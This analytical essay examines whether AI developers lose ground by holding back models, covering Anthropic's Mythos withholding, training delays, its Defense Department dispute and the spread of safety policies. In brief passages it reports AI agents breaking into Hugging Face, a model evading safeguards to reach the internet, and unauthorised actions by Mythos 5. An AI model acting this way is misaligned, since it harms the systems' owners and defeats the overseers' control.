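Google lost more by waiting. It had invented much of the technology behind modern chatbots, and by 2021 its researchers had built one called LaMDA, which Google demonstrated but did not open to the public. Its managers worried about false and offensive answers, and about the harm these could do to the reputation of a company that depends on search, so its safety and business reasons for caution are hard to separate. Two of the researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left and founded their own chatbot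 company, Character.AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google opened its competing chatbot, Bard, to some users less than four months later.

Google's technical loss was temporary. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), the technology columnist M.G. Siegler recalls that the race caught Google unprepared despite what should have been a head start of years. Google then recovered, perhaps even to first place by some measures, before it fell behind again for reasons that had little to do with restraint. But it could not regain the chance to give most people their first conversation with a chatbot, because OpenAI had already done that.

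Anthropic also had a chatbot before ChatGPT. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, in part because it did not want to speed up the field. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, Anthropic opened the first Claude only to users it had approved, and the general public got access with Claude 2 on 11 July 2023. That was more than seven months after ChatGPT's release.

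If Anthropic hoped to prevent a race by holding its model back, it delayed one by a few months at most, which supports the claim that others would go ahead anyway. It is harder to say what Anthropic lost. It may have missed the chance to become the AI company everyone had heard of, but it was small in 2022, and ChatGPT's success also depended on a simple free product and enough computing power to serve millions of people.

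The loss did not stop Anthropic from growing. In May 2026 it raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, above OpenAI's for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Axios's *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed Anthropic's position largely to its early focus on selling to companies, and warned that the lead could be fleeting. Missing the consumer market may have pushed Anthropic towards a better one, though that is a guess.

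### Claude Mythos

Amodei's main example is more recent. In October 2026, he defended Anthropic's record by saying that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months, as Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility*. The wait lasted from February to June. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to the technology blog Tech Trenches, which quoted his post on X.

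Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave access only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners were to use it to find and fix flaws in important software. In its own tests, Anthropic had found that Mythos could discover and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. Bloomberg's report on the decision appeared in Ukrainian on iPress as *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*. An unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches.

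Anthropic published a comparison with its rivals' best models in the system card, the technical report that comes with a new model. To show how big the lead was, the table gives some of the scores, in per cent, as they appear in R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 77.8 | 57.7 | 54.2 |
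| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 82.0 | 75.1 | 68.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 64.7 | 52.1 | 51.4 |
| USAMO 2026 (olympiad mathematics) | 97.6 | 95.2 | 74.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.5 | 92.8 | 94.3 |

Mythos was far ahead in software engineering but roughly level with a rival in mathematics and science, where scores were already close to the maximum. The writer Ramez Naam placed it on Epoch's index and found it only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models, according to Mowshowitz in *Claude Mythos #3*. A lead of three or four months would equal about 4 or 5 points on the index. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether Naam's analysis meant anything. If Naam is right, Amodei's "several-month" lead describes coding and hacking better than general ability.

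OpenAI was not far behind. When Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI was already finishing a product with stronger cyber capabilities, which it planned to offer to selected partners. That same month it gave GPT-5.4-Cyber a limited release much like that of Mythos, although Mowshowitz, in *AI #164*, called the model less capable. GPT-5.5 soon came close to Mythos on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a computer network. Anthropic had withheld Mythos because of its cyber capabilities, and the company's lead in that area seems to have shrunk quickly.

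Anthropic expected the field as a whole to take longer. According to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026), it estimated on 2 June that many other companies might have models of this class within six to 12 months, and might release them without similar safeguards. OpenAI's quick progress is consistent with this estimate, because the first rival to catch up will normally do so well before the rest. So the four months gave people repairing software some time, even if the closest competitor needed little longer than that.

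None of this shows that OpenAI caught up because Anthropic held back. OpenAI had begun work on its cyber product before it could know what Anthropic would do with Mythos, and GPT-5.5 would presumably have been just as good if Mythos had gone on general sale in April. Anthropic gave up the chance to sell Mythos widely while it was ahead. Withholding the model may even have slowed some rivals slightly, because they couldn't query it and train their own models on its answers. Bloomberg noted that US companies want to stop Chinese developers from using this technique, called distillation.

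Anthropic's sales showed no obvious damage while Mythos, its best model, was off the market. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April and $47 billion at its May funding round, according to company disclosures reported in Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Anthropic also overtook OpenAI in value while it held the model back. It might have grown even faster with Mythos on sale.

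Anthropic might not have grown much faster by selling Mythos widely, though. Mythos is a large, expensive model, and the company was already struggling to serve its existing customers, so wide sales would have taken capacity from other products. R&D World noted that, days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped people from using their Claude subscriptions with outside agent tools such as OpenClaw, and concluded that scarce computing power probably influenced the decision to restrict Mythos. If so, Anthropic gave up less than four months of full sales, but its decision was also less of a sacrifice for safety than Amodei's account suggests.

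A developer can also profit from a model it never sells. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that in 2024 Anthropic finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and did not release it, but used it to produce training data for a smaller model it did sell, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* repeats this account. Outsiders who see only what is on sale can mistake such a choice for restraint, or think the developer has fallen behind.

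That June, the White House used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after officials learned of a way to get round Fable's safeguards. The shutdown had lasted a week when Mowshowitz wrote *AI #173*. Anthropic didn't choose the shutdown, so any revenue it lost in that time should be counted separately from the revenue it voluntarily gave up between February and June.

### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

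OpenAI also held back in 2026, but mostly after something had gone wrong. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September it again delayed training of its most powerful models after one got round its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

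The most visible loss was OpenAI's planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company stopped on 28 September. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported that the model had done badly in safety evaluations.

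Anthropic was the obvious candidate to gain when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's decision may have prolonged Anthropic's lead, but it can't have created it, because Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier, on 22 September. About a month after that release, Mowshowitz judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available, at least until OpenAI released the 6.2 versions of its models.

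The training pauses are even harder to connect with a loss. OpenAI did well against Anthropic in the third quarter, when both of OpenAI's pauses took place. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra was one reason Anthropic had struggled. But a company's sales in any quarter depend on models it trained earlier, so a pause in August would hurt sales months later, if at all.

Around the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks, after incidents that included unauthorised actions by Mythos 5. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described Anthropic as the second of the leading labs to reveal such a pause. When two rivals pause at about the same time, each loses less ground to the other, though a rival that kept going could still have gained on both.

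These pauses are a poor test of what developers lose through voluntary caution, because a company whose agents break into other people's computers has commercial and legal reasons to stop, whatever it thinks about the long-term danger. OpenAI's customers would hardly have wanted a model that ignored the limits they set. OpenAI still maintains that a company more careful than its rivals will lose to them unless the whole industry follows common safety rules, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI's experience in 2026 doesn't show whether this is true.

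### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's next act of restraint was more deliberate. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had caused it. Anthropic wanted to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions. The company will extend the delay if the work is not good enough by January.

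Anthropic was also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). (It has separately promised to wait 14 days before using a new model to help build more capable ones.)

In Part 2 of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) admitted that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. He called the resulting delay substantial, given how close together the leading companies are.

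The delay has taken up Anthropic's staff as well as its time. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from training and related teams to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. The second group is only around 2% of the company's roughly 5,300 employees at the end of September, but it includes people who would otherwise have worked on making models more capable. Some of their new work also has commercial value, because it protects Anthropic's lead from anyone who might steal the model weights. Smaller research projects have continued, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time but far from all of it.

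#### Did the delay really happen?

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. Tech Trenches pointed out that the company's own documents are the only source for both the November date and the delay, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is finished. Training runs also slip for ordinary reasons. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Anthropic's timetable for Claude 3.5 Opus had slipped, and did not mention any decision to hold the model back. If the new run would not have been ready in November anyway, the company lost less than six weeks by waiting until January.

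Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in its S-1, which is better evidence than the essay. An S-1 is the registration document that a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. In the version published on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to guard against theft. NDTV ran a news agency report on the filing under the title *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. A false statement in an S-1 carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believed that Anthropic had postponed something. The filing makes the delay credible, but no one can use it to check the length of the delay against a realistic plan.

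Critics also noticed that Anthropic had not delayed other models. It released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for the industry to slow down, and released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, Anthropic said the call to slow down had mostly concerned future models able to automate AI research completely, for which current safeguards would not be enough. That position is coherent, but it means the company postponed a product for next year while still selling its current models.

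#### What investors made of it

Anthropic told investors that safety could cost them money. In the S-1, it wrote that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that took fewer, and that pausing training could delay revenue and put it behind. Companies list every risk they can think of in a filing's risk section, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings show that Anthropic considered such losses possible, not that it had suffered any.

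On the day Amodei published his essay, Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45. Several things could explain the rise, so it doesn't show that investors reward restraint.

One is that MSCI, a company that compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever their managers thought of the essay. The timing of the rise doesn't show how much this mattered. The shares were already up about 11% shortly after 1 p.m. in New York, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, but other traders could have bought early because they knew the funds would have to buy.

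The shares were also recovering before the essay appeared. Anthropic had sold them at $83 each, and after a strong first day they fell to $73.85 on 25 November. The gain on 30 November implies a previous close of $91.88, about 24% above that low. Careful investors had also known about the delay for five weeks. The new information included a proposal for laws that Anthropic could afford to follow more easily than a smaller rival, and some investors may have liked it for that reason. At most, the share price shows that the delay did not cause a visible panic.

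#### Revenue and customers

Anthropic's growth slowed in 2026, but before the delay could have had any effect. Its revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter and by 45% in the third, when it reached $16.8 billion. The third quarter ended on 30 September, and the postponed training was not due to begin until November. Mowshowitz blamed customers' dislike of several versions of Opus, some customers' objections to how long Anthropic kept their Fable data, and strong competition from Astra. He also mentioned claims that summer is a slow season. He expected sales to pick up because Opus 5.5 had arrived late in the quarter.

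Holding a model back for long could still cost a developer revenue later. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its most recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's account of the S-1. But a delay would put less revenue at risk than that figure suggests, because many customers would keep using an older Claude if no new one came out.

Suppose that all of Anthropic's growth depends on new models, that revenue keeps growing by 45% a quarter, and that the delay moves the whole schedule back by six weeks. By this rough calculation, revenue at any later date would be about 16% lower than without the delay, or about $2.6 billion on sales of $16.8 billion a quarter. The loss would be smaller if Anthropic kept improving its existing models in the meantime, and larger if customers left during the gap and did not return.

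Some customers are already moving to open models, apparently because of price. On Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different AI models, open models handled more than half of all text in August, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Mythos was off the market for part of that period, but this probably doesn't explain the shift, since people who switched to cheap open models were unlikely to be waiting for one of the most expensive models. If Anthropic delays releases too long, it could lose price-sensitive customers first, because it would have less to offer them for its higher price.

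#### Gemini 4

Google did not appear to slow down. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, ending with Gemini 4 Neon. Google says that Neon ranks first on the coding agent index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Some readers of Amodei's essay thought they were watching a less hesitant rival take the lead while Anthropic held back.

The training delay cannot be the reason. Even without it, a model that Anthropic began pretraining in November could not have competed with Neon on 18 November, because pretraining a frontier model takes far longer than that, and further training and safety tests follow. Google had also started work on Gemini 4 long before anyone outside Anthropic knew of the delay.

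The hold on finished models is a more plausible cause. If Anthropic had a better coding model ready in mid-November and kept it from the public, Google may have taken first place because of Anthropic's caution. But Anthropic had released two models only nine days before Neon appeared, so the hold either started after that or did not cover them. To settle the question, one would have to know which models Anthropic was holding back on 18 November and how well they could code. It is just as possible that Google had the better model that week, since some company usually takes the lead every couple of months.

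The postponed training run will matter later, probably in 2027, when Anthropic would otherwise have had a new model to sell. A rival that releases a better model in those weeks could take customers and first place from Anthropic, though if Epoch's seven-week median still holds, that would not be unusual even without a delay. Outsiders will see when Anthropic's model comes out, but they will have only the company's word for when it would have come out without the delay.

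## What happened when Anthropic refused the US military's terms?

In the cases so far, developers held back models or training. In February 2026 Anthropic instead refused a customer, the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Within a day or so, OpenAI agreed to supply the department, so the case is an unusually direct test of whether a rival will take work that a cautious developer refuses.

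Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the company was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. The department was using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things. According to Tom's Hardware, the dispute put a $200 million contract at risk.

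### Two exceptions to "any lawful use"

In a statement dated 26 February, Amodei named two uses that Anthropic would not allow: mass surveillance of people in the United States, and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human taking part. He thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence and did not oppose them on principle, but he considered today's models too unreliable to run them. He said the department had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on reliability.

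The department wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use. This would have permitted some of the surveillance that worried Amodei, because the US government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. He feared that AI could assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. Anthropic was therefore asking for a veto over some lawful uses.

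The department had a serious case against such a veto. It worried that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). An elected government, unlike a software supplier, also answers to voters for how it fights. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But a court later relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate Claude's terms of use. These accounts seem to conflict, but both could be true, for instance if Anthropic was only answering a question about its terms.

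The two sides also disagree about how much Anthropic ruled out. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). If he is right, the dispute went beyond the two narrow exceptions Anthropic describes.

### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

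The department gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February to agree. It threatened to cancel the contract, to label the company a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law, to force Anthropic to remove the safeguards. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Scientific American reported that an unnamed senior official had promised to make Anthropic "pay a price".

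Anthropic held to its two exceptions in the same week that it removed the promise to pause from its RSP. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said he would apply the supply-risk label to the company. He made the formal decision on 3 March under two laws. Anthropic challenged it in two courts on 9 March, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

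Anthropic won in California, where Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures provisionally in March and permanently on 27 August. In the August decision, she found that the government had punished the company for its views. She wrote in a 59-page ruling that the government could not impose "sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique" (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). She left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, and Popular AI considered this distinction between ending purchases and imposing penalties the central point of the ruling (*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

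Anthropic lost in Washington on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the label by two votes to one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). The law used in California concerns sabotage by an adversary, but FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate or disrupt a product, and the majority held that the person need not mean harm. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, it was enough that Claude's training could constrain military operations. The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. Lin had found nearly the opposite on the same facts.

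Some of the evidence was weak. The majority cited times when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had later fixed those problems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The dissenting judge thought FASCSA did require malicious intent.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by early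 December. For now the department can keep Claude out of its own work and the work contractors do for it, but Lin's order still blocks the wider ban.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It published the main clauses the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and on 2 March it announced stricter wording on surveillance. The table compares these terms with what Anthropic had asked for.

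| Subject | Anthropic's request | OpenAI's first terms | Added by 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | All lawful uses except two | All lawful purposes, subject to safety and oversight rules | No change |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance, even where it is legal | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, as existing law defines the limits | No deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with purchased data; the NSA and similar agencies would need a new agreement |
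| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons for now | The model may not independently direct weapons where law or department policy requires human control | No change |

On surveillance, the final terms come close to what Anthropic wanted. They cover purchased records, which was Amodei's example, and forbid any deliberate surveillance of Americans, not only mass surveillance. But the ban applies to intentional surveillance "consistent with applicable laws", which leaves room to argue about whether it covers information on Americans that the military collects while watching someone else.

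The terms on weapons are looser. OpenAI's contract only forbids the model from directing weapons where another rule already requires human control. The department directive it cites requires testing and appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but does not ban fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic wanted to exclude such weapons even if the directive allowed them.

OpenAI's main answer was that it would supply the model only through the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. This is a good answer for a drone that has to fly without a connection, but a weaker one for a system that receives its targets from a data centre. OpenAI also said that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so the department could not loosen the limits by changing its own policy. The published clauses show this most clearly for the weapons directive,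 which the contract cites by date.

OpenAI argued that its limits were easier to enforce than Anthropic's because it would run and update its own filters and keep engineers with security clearance involved. It claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's, though it based that comparison on what it knew of Anthropic's contract. It also claimed that other, unnamed AI companies had reduced or removed their guardrails for national security work. If so, the department could have found a less careful supplier than OpenAI.

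This makes the department's position harder to understand, because in court it treated Anthropic's ability to influence Claude as a danger, yet it let OpenAI run live filters on the model it was buying. Technical control is therefore unlikely to have been its only objection. Anthropic insisted on a contractual right to refuse lawful uses, which OpenAI gave up.

On paper, OpenAI was more willing than Anthropic and somewhat less strict about weapons, but it was not careless. It had stayed out of classified work until then because it thought its safeguards were not ready. It also opposed the label on Anthropic and asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company. By July, OpenAI stated without qualification in its published principles that its contracts allowed no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier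 Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That is stricter than the clause it published in February. Outsiders cannot check what happens on classified networks, so they have to judge OpenAI mostly by the documents it chose to publish.

The military took much longer to stop using Claude than to sign a replacement contract. It used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting repeated by Freedom Bunker. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was about to complete a fast-tracked move and had begun using frontier models adapted for the military. The department's deadline for ending all work with Anthropic was 30 September, seven months after OpenAI's agreement. In November, Michael said that the department no longer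 used Claude for "war activities".

The seven-month delay was significant, but Anthropic's safeguards did not leave the military without AI. Claude stayed in use throughout, and Amodei had promised to help with the transition so that operations would not suffer.

### What Anthropic lost and gained

The direct loss was small. Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026), and the whole contract was worth $200 million, about 0.6% of that. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reported from the company's prospectus that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue. Amodei claimed that Anthropic had already given up more, "several hundred million dollars", by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

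The label put far more of Anthropic's business at risk than losing the contract did. CGTN (2026) reported in April that the company's executives said the label could cost it billions of dollars in lost business and reputation. They were asking courts to lift the label at the time, so they had a reason to stress the harm. In its October prospectus, the company warned that customers might delay or decide against purchases, or demand extra contractual protection, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Defence contractors have the most reason to hesitate. They are allowed to use Claude in non-military work, but some may find it simpler to avoid it altogether than to keep it out of every military project.

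Any such losses are hard to see in Anthropic's results. Its revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from over 950 to over 11,900 in the year to 30 September, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. That year began five months before the dispute, and demand for Claude was rising quickly for other reasons, so we can't tell from the figures whether the refusal attracted customers or put some off. The figures do show that the company could afford to refuse. A smaller developer that depended on military contracts might not have survived the same treatment.

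Anthropic also kept working with other parts of the US government. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that vetted cybersecurity teams in the US public sector could now use Claude Mythos 5.2 on a government cloud service. Approved customers there may use it on data covered by US arms-export rules. During the earlier trial programme, an analyst at the contractor Booz Allen used a previous Mythos model to review eight working systems in 12 days.

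The refusal also brought Anthropic some prominent allies. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the full appeals court to rehear its case (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). A think tank aligned with Trump supported the department and cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026). A company's warnings about its product can therefore be used against it. Court briefs show what organised groups think, but they are a poor guide to what voters thought of the dispute.

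### Did the refusal change anything?

On one reading, Anthropic's refusal changed nothing in practice. The military got a frontier model for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic lost whatever influence it had as a supplier. By that reading, the case confirms that others will do what one company refuses to do, at least when the company is refusing a sale and a competitor has a similar product ready.

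Anthropic's refusal can also be read as turning a clause in a private contract into a public question. Within a week, OpenAI had published parts of its own agreement and added a ban on using purchased data to track Americans. OpenAI said the addition was meant to make its principles clear, and did not credit Anthropic. But Amodei had raised the same problem four days earlier, so the dispute probably influenced the change. OpenAI now also says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI.

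The second reading seems better supported for surveillance, and the first for weapons, where the published contract remained less strict than Anthropic had demanded. The publicity also had a downside, because the D.C. Circuit's ruling may let the government use FASCSA against any US supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. If the ruling stands, the next developer that wants such limits will know that refusing the government's terms can get it blacklisted as well as lose it the contract.

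The case offers limited evidence about competition between AI companies. The contract OpenAI took over was tiny compared with Anthropic's other business, and the larger threat came from the government, which can punish a supplier in ways that no competitor or ordinary customer can. Anthropic also kept training and selling new models throughout the dispute without slowing its research, so its experience is little guide to what would happen to a developer that stopped.

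## Do rivals copy a cautious developer's safety practices?

OpenAI tightened its terms on surveillance within days of Anthropic's refusal. Amodei thinks Anthropic often changes its rivals' behaviour, and he founded the company partly because he expected it to. If he is right, Anthropic's presence could lower everyone's risk, which would put *a* in the break-even calculation below 1.

### How a race to the top is meant to work

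Amodei describes several ways for good practice to spread. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and its detailed risk analyses can help the public oversee the whole industry. Anthropic can also put pressure on rivals through hiring. Many of its recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have mentioned a practice, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He compares all this to Adam Smith's invisible hand and believes people underestimate it because nobody organises it.

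He denies that a race to the top means hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. But he admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the field. So when Anthropic has the most influence over its rivals' safety, it also speeds them up the most.

The story about recruits is plausible, since the leading companies compete for the same few people. But Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies, so outsiders cannot check it. Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries slightly that recruits may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the company they rejected a false impression of how much the practice matters to them.

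### From one safety policy to twelve

Written safety policies are the best-documented case. Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Days later, sixteen companies promised to produce similar policies at a summit in Seoul. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed ones, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

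The Seoul commitments resembled the original RSP. Signatories promised to set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not stay below them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes this wording and reports that eight of the eventual twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still not published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists Mistral, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute as having none, while IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.

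Government pressure explains the timing of the later policies better than Anthropic's example does. The Seoul commitments set the Paris summit of February 2025 as a deadline, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their policies that month. If recruits and customers had been the main influence, the three companies would have had no particular reason to publish within weeks of each other, about a year and a half after Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy.

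The Seoul commitments cannot explain OpenAI's policy, which came five months before them. But OpenAI was already under some official pressure, because the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit. OpenAI could also have taken the idea of such a policy from METR, which had introduced it earlier in 2023, rather than from Anthropic.

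Still, the first policies showed governments that a company could write down thresholds in advance and connect them to safeguards, and governments used the Seoul text to ask other companies to do the same. Anthropic probably influenced what the later policies contained more than when they appeared, and much of that influence went through governments.

### What the other companies adopted

In December 2025 METR compared the twelve published policies. All twelve covered safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine included conditions for halting a release. Only eight included conditions for halting development, which could be far more expensive for a company than reviewing its policy from time to time. Amazon and xAI, for example, had conditions for halting a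 release but none for halting development.

The comparison used version 2.2 of the RSP, so one of those eight halting conditions was Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company dropped two months later.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies are very similar in places. Anthropic's threshold for biological and chemical weapons was a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. OpenAI's was a model that could give people with a similar background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Cohere's policy is less similar. It covers harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which are mostly not the catastrophes that the RSP was about.

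Schaffelder, Campos and Papadatos (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, tried to measure how strong the twelve policies were. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. Their 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

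These scores fit a weak race to the top. Anthropic led, as Amodei's account would predict, but more than two years after the first RSP, the typical company scored only about half as much. Schaffelder and colleagues calculated that a company with the best practices of all twelve would score 54%, so Anthropic could have gained at least 20 points by adopting practices from the companies it was meant to influence.

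Anthropic's 34% is a grade for its documents, not a measure of how safe its models are, and a company can behave better or worse than its documents promise. Schaffelder and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They object that the commitments were too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

### Promises that depend on rivals

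Competitors can also copy each other's exceptions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

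Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause, but Anthropic had already written a similar exception into its RSP in October 2024. OpenAI's clause was stricter in one respect, because it required the other developer to have released its system, while Anthropic's required only that the developer be close to passing a threshold. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 also warned that the company's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. We cannot tell whether any of the three companies copied another, because they all had the same obvious reason to want an exception.

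Such clauses are reasonable for each company individually, since a safeguard may do little good if an equally dangerous model is available without it. But together they make several companies' precautions depend on the least careful developer. If one company relaxes its safeguards in response to a reckless release, the next can cite both the release and the first company's decision. OpenAI's conditions would slow this process, and outsiders would at least know it had begun, because OpenAI has to announce any adjustment.

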